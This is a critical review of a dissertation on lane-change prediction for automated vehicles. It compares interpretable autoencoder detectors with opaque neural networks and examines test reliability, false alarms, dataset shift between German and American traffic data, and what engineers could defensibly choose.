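De Candido attributes the loss of accuracy to interpretability, but his comparison doesn't establish this, because the two designs also differ in what they learn. The convolutional network learned from labelled examples to distinguish the three manoeuvres, whereas each autoencoder learned from examples of only one and never learned what distinguishes it from the others. He also didn't test a small decision tree or an additive model on the same signals. *Interpretable Classifiers Based on Time-Series Motifs for Lane Change Prediction*,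 also from the Technical University of Munich, uses another interpretable method, based on short stretches of movement that represent typical driving behaviour. Until somebody compares such models on the same test, we can't assume that the gap in accuracy applies to interpretable models other than the autoencoder design.

### How much the test can prove

The dissertation doesn't state how many lane changes were in the test set, but the number can be inferred from the percentages. Every reliability figure in the table fits 442 left and 497 right changes. For example, 441 of 442 is 99.77%, and 450 of 497 is 90.54%. De Candido reserved a fifth of the data for testing, and these counts are close to a fifth of the lane changes he extracted from highD for the shift study.

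Consecutive one-second inputs overlap almost completely, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. De Candido's description does not make clear whether he split inputs or whole manoeuvres, but the counts of 442 and 497 suggest whole manoeuvres. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) explicitly states the safer practice of keeping all inputs from the same group of trajectories in the same subset.

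The convolutional network detected all 939 lane changes. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.32%, which isn't enough to show that it meets the invented limit of 0.1% missed cut-ins. The 0.32% bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and they may not be, because all the lane changes come from six stretches of road.

The tuned interpretable detector with all three autoencoders failed to reliably detect 69 of the 939 (7.3%). Some of these failures may be harmless, such as an alarm that disappears for a moment and returns. But even if nine in ten were harmless, the rate of the remaining failures would be about seven times the limit.

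The network's perfect score also does not reflect false alarms. Each four-second recording yields 76 inputs, 0.04 seconds apart, so the longest possible warning time in this test is 76 × 0.04 = 3.04 seconds. The convolutional network's average warning time equals this maximum, so it must have recognised nearly every lane change at the first opportunity, and most of its errors must be false alarms during lane keeping. Its average recall over the three classes was 99.74%, which implies false alarms on roughly 0.5% to 0.8% of lane-keeping inputs.

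At 25 inputs a second, that is 400 to 700 false alarms an hour for each car the network tracks. They probably come in runs, and some may be correct warnings about cars that changed lanes just after the recording ended, but a vehicle still couldn't brake hard at every alarm.

### Exchanging accuracy for earlier warning

De Candido first set each threshold at the mean error on validation data plus three standard deviations. He then searched for better left and right thresholds, which raised the macro-averaged F1 score on the test data from 89.3% to 95.0%.

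The two thresholds conflict because each appears in both rules. A left alarm requires the left autoencoder's error to be below the left threshold, and a right alarm requires the same error to be at or above it. Raising the left threshold therefore makes left alarms easier to trigger and right alarms harder. On the validation data, the average warning exceeded 2.90 seconds for right changes only when the left threshold was below 0.000205, and for left changes only when it was at least 0.000205. De Candido chose 0.000272, which gave an F1 score above 94% but shortened the warning for right changes.

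Raising the lane-keeping threshold makes detections more reliable but shortens the warning. In the test with eight-second recordings, a low threshold gave average warnings of 3.51 seconds for left changes and 3.15 seconds for right changes, but only about 73% of detections were reliable. A high threshold raised reliability to 94.4% for left changes and 96.0% for right changes.

The best opaque network in that test, the LSTM, reached 97.06% and 96.58%, with warnings of 3.78 and 3.53 seconds. The near-perfect reliability of the opaque networks therefore doesn't hold on longer recordings. Part of the drop comes from the definition of reliability, under which an alarm is unreliable if it appears seven seconds early, disappears and then returns.

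The readable detector makes it clearer than an opaque network does which condition each threshold controls. De Candido presents adjustable thresholds themselves as an advantage over the LSTM, whose performance, he writes, can't directly be adapted to the requirements, but an engineer can also move the confidence threshold of an opaque network.

### What the errors explain about late detections

Several seconds before a lane change, a car usually still drives straight in its lane. All three autoencoders were trained on such driving and can reconstruct it, so the detector has no basis for an alarm. Their reconstruction errors diverge only once the car starts to move differently, which explains why the interpretable detector tends to react late. One possible remedy, which De Candido also proposes, is to train separate autoencoders for different times before the change.

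He illustrates the errors with one recording of each manoeuvre. In the right change, the left autoencoder's error rose above its threshold 4.2 seconds before the car crossed the line, and the detector raised the alarm. The GRU had reacted earlier but then went back to "lane keeping" for a while, and nothing in the network explains why. In the left change, the interpretable detector gave 3.5 seconds of warning, more than any of the opaque networks. These examples show how an investigator could use the errors, but the opaque networks did better on average.

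### Clearer features and a monitor

In the feature study, De Candido tried to make opaque networks easier to inspect. He added a training penalty that pulls the features of each input towards the centre of a cluster, so that the clusters match the manoeuvres more closely on a plot. Of ten networks, five lost between 2.8 and 6.7 points of accuracy, three changed by less than 0.3 points, and two gained 1.0 and 3.6 points.

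Some of the loss seems to be only an apparent trade-off. Two of the five models that did worse with the penalty stopped training after 22 passes through the data, compared with 72 and 111 passes without it. De Candido attributes such early stops to diverging training and recommends better tuning.

The clusters can also serve as a monitor, which rejects an output if the features lie nearest to the cluster of a different manoeuvre. For one ordinarily trained convolutional network, the monitor raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.3% while rejecting 6.3% of inputs. It therefore caught about 35% of the errors, and about half of the outputs it rejected were wrong. Random rejection would have caught only 6% of the errors. De Candido tested the monitor only on highD, so its value on unfamiliar traffic is unknown.

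### From German to American traffic

Cars in highD drive faster on average, while NGSIM has much smaller gaps between vehicles. Lane changes make up 12.6% of the highD recordings that De Candido extracted and 3.3% of the NGSIM ones. Right changes are slightly more common than left ones in highD, but left changes are three times as common as right ones in NGSIM. Before training, he converted NGSIM's American units, reduced highD to ten measurements a second to match NGSIM, and selected equal numbers of each manoeuvre.

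The datasets still differed clearly. A classifier trained to tell which dataset a recording came from was right 97.3% of the time, compared with about half the time when both groups came from the same dataset. A second test used the maximum mean discrepancy, which in effect compares the averages of many functions of the inputs. When De Candido shuffled recordings between the datasets, he almost never got a discrepancy as large as the real one (p = 0.001).

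The classifier was still right 94% to 95% of the time when it received only left changes, only right changes or only lane keeping. De Candido takes this as evidence of a concept shift, but a covariate shift, such as the higher speeds in Germany, could produce the same result.

Nearly all of the ten networks trained on highD exceeded 95% accuracy on new highD recordings but stayed below 35% on NGSIM. A program that always output "lane keeping" would score 20% or 33%, depending on how De Candido balanced the inputs, so the networks were almost useless on NGSIM. His abstract gives the loss in accuracy as up to 70%, while the chapter gives an average of 72%. The two figures agree if the first is in percentage points and the second is relative, as in a fall from 97% to 27%.

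When networks were trained on NGSIM and tested on highD, accuracy fell by only 25% on average. This doesn't make NGSIM the better training set, because networks trained on it were less accurate even on NGSIM, so their accuracy had less room to fall. De Candido suggests that dataset size is one reason, since he had 1,500 balanced recordings from NGSIM and 6,822 from highD. Training on equally large samples of both would show how much of the asymmetry comes from size.

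Besides coming from different countries, the NGSIM and highD data were recorded by different methods and in different decades, NGSIM in the 2000s and highD in the 2010s. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) also trains on NGSIM and tests on highD, so it has the same problem, and only 307 NGSIM lane changes remain after filtering.

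Data preparation may have added a shortcut. If a car has no lane on one side, De Candido sets the distances to vehicles on that side to zero. On a road with two lanes in each direction, these zeros reveal which way any lane change must go, but on a wider road they seldom do. Retraining the networks without the zeros would show whether the networks relied on them.

### Learning the new country without forgetting the old one

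De Candido then fine-tuned the networks on the second dataset with an adjustable loss:

loss = (1 − ζ) × classification loss on the new data + ζ × squared distance between the old and new features

The second term compares the features that the original and the fine-tuned network compute for the same new recording. With ζ = 0, networks first trained on highD learned the NGSIM traffic but lost much of their accuracy on highD. With ζ close to 1, they kept their highD accuracy and still improved on NGSIM. Values in between gave compromises between the two. When a GRU was first trained on NGSIM and then fine-tuned on highD, ζ had less effect and the results varied more.

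The method needs labelled recordings from the new country but none from the old one, which is useful if the law forbids exporting the original data. A team that has both datasets should also try training on them together, a baseline that De Candido doesn't report. Or it could keep one network per country and use the navigation system to switch between them. That would avoid the trade-off, because no single network would have to work in both countries.

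### The missing measurements

De Candido tested the interpretable detector only on highD, and he didn't test how it or the convolutional network he compared it with performs under attack. The 70-point loss in the shift study doesn't show how well the detector would work on other data. The networks in that study used the gaps to other vehicles, which differ greatly between the datasets. The networks in the detector comparison didn't use these gaps, so they may or may not cope better with American traffic.

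Running the detector on NGSIM isn't straightforward, because the detector needs the distances to the lane markings, which the shift study left out because they weren't common to both datasets. A more practical test would use exiD, a set of drone recordings from seven German motorway interchanges. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports that exiD follows the same recording and annotation procedures as highD, so a drop in accuracy would be easier to attribute to the road layout and the traffic. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports that lane numbers in exiD don't always run in order around ramps, so a team has to derive the direction of each lane change from the road layout.

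An attack test could use the earlier threat model, in which a driver alters the measured sideways speed by up to 0.2 metres per second. The interpretable detector may be vulnerable, because an attacker can get the output "lane keeping" just by making the movement hard to rebuild. If ±2 metres per second corresponds to the detector's normalised range of ±1, a change of 0.2 metres per second shifts each of 25 values by 0.1. If the autoencoder rebuilds none of this change, the squared error rises by 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is about 900 times the left threshold. The autoencoder may rebuild much of the change, so a test is needed to find out whether the detector is vulnerable.

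Two more measurements are missing for every candidate. One is the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, where lane keeping is far more common than in a balanced test set. The other is performance on data from the vehicle's own sensors, because a vehicle in traffic has to track cars that lorries partly hide, while a drone records every car from above.

### What would change the choice

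The convolutional network is 4.36 points more accurate on familiar inputs than the better interpretable version. Suppose the interpretable version were 30 points more accurate on shifted inputs. The break-even share u then follows from 4.36 × (1 − u) = 30 × u and is 12.7%. Other assumed advantages give these results:

| Assumed advantage of the interpretable version on shifted inputs | Share of shifted inputs above which it is more accurate overall |
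|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% |
| 30 points | 13% |
| 60 points | 7% |

No measurement supports any of these advantages, and the interpretable version could just as well be worse under shift. The table still helps with planning. If the team expects 3% of inputs to be shifted, even a 60-point advantage on those inputs wouldn't make the interpretable version more accurate overall. The team therefore doesn't need the shift test to rank the versions by average accuracy, but would still need it to check any separate limit on errors in unfamiliar conditions.

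### A decision an engineer could defend

An engineer could defend rejecting the interpretable detector as the main lane-change function. Its reliability is far too low for the invented requirement, and an assessor can't get enough of an overview from its rules to justify a special effort to save it. Its autoencoders could still be useful as a monitor that triggers the fallback when none of them can reconstruct a movement. The team would have to measure how many of the main network's errors this catches.

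The convolutional network is the better provisional choice, but it isn't ready to control a vehicle. The team could limit the operational design domain to straight German motorways and run the network in shadow mode on the vehicle's own sensor data. Before relying on it, they would need to show that it meets the 0.1% limit, which takes several thousand independent cut-ins. They should also measure the false alarm rate. Unless it is much lower than the test suggests, an alarm alone should only make the vehicle widen the gap to the car ahead, and hard braking should require separate confirmation.

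During the same months, the team should train a decision tree and an additive model on the same signals, and tune them as much as the network. If the team has made the assessor's overview a minimum requirement, the network fails it too, and only the tree and the additive model remain. If the overview is not a minimum requirement, and the additive model also stays within the limits on misses and false alarms, the engineer would need a new reason to choose the opaque network.
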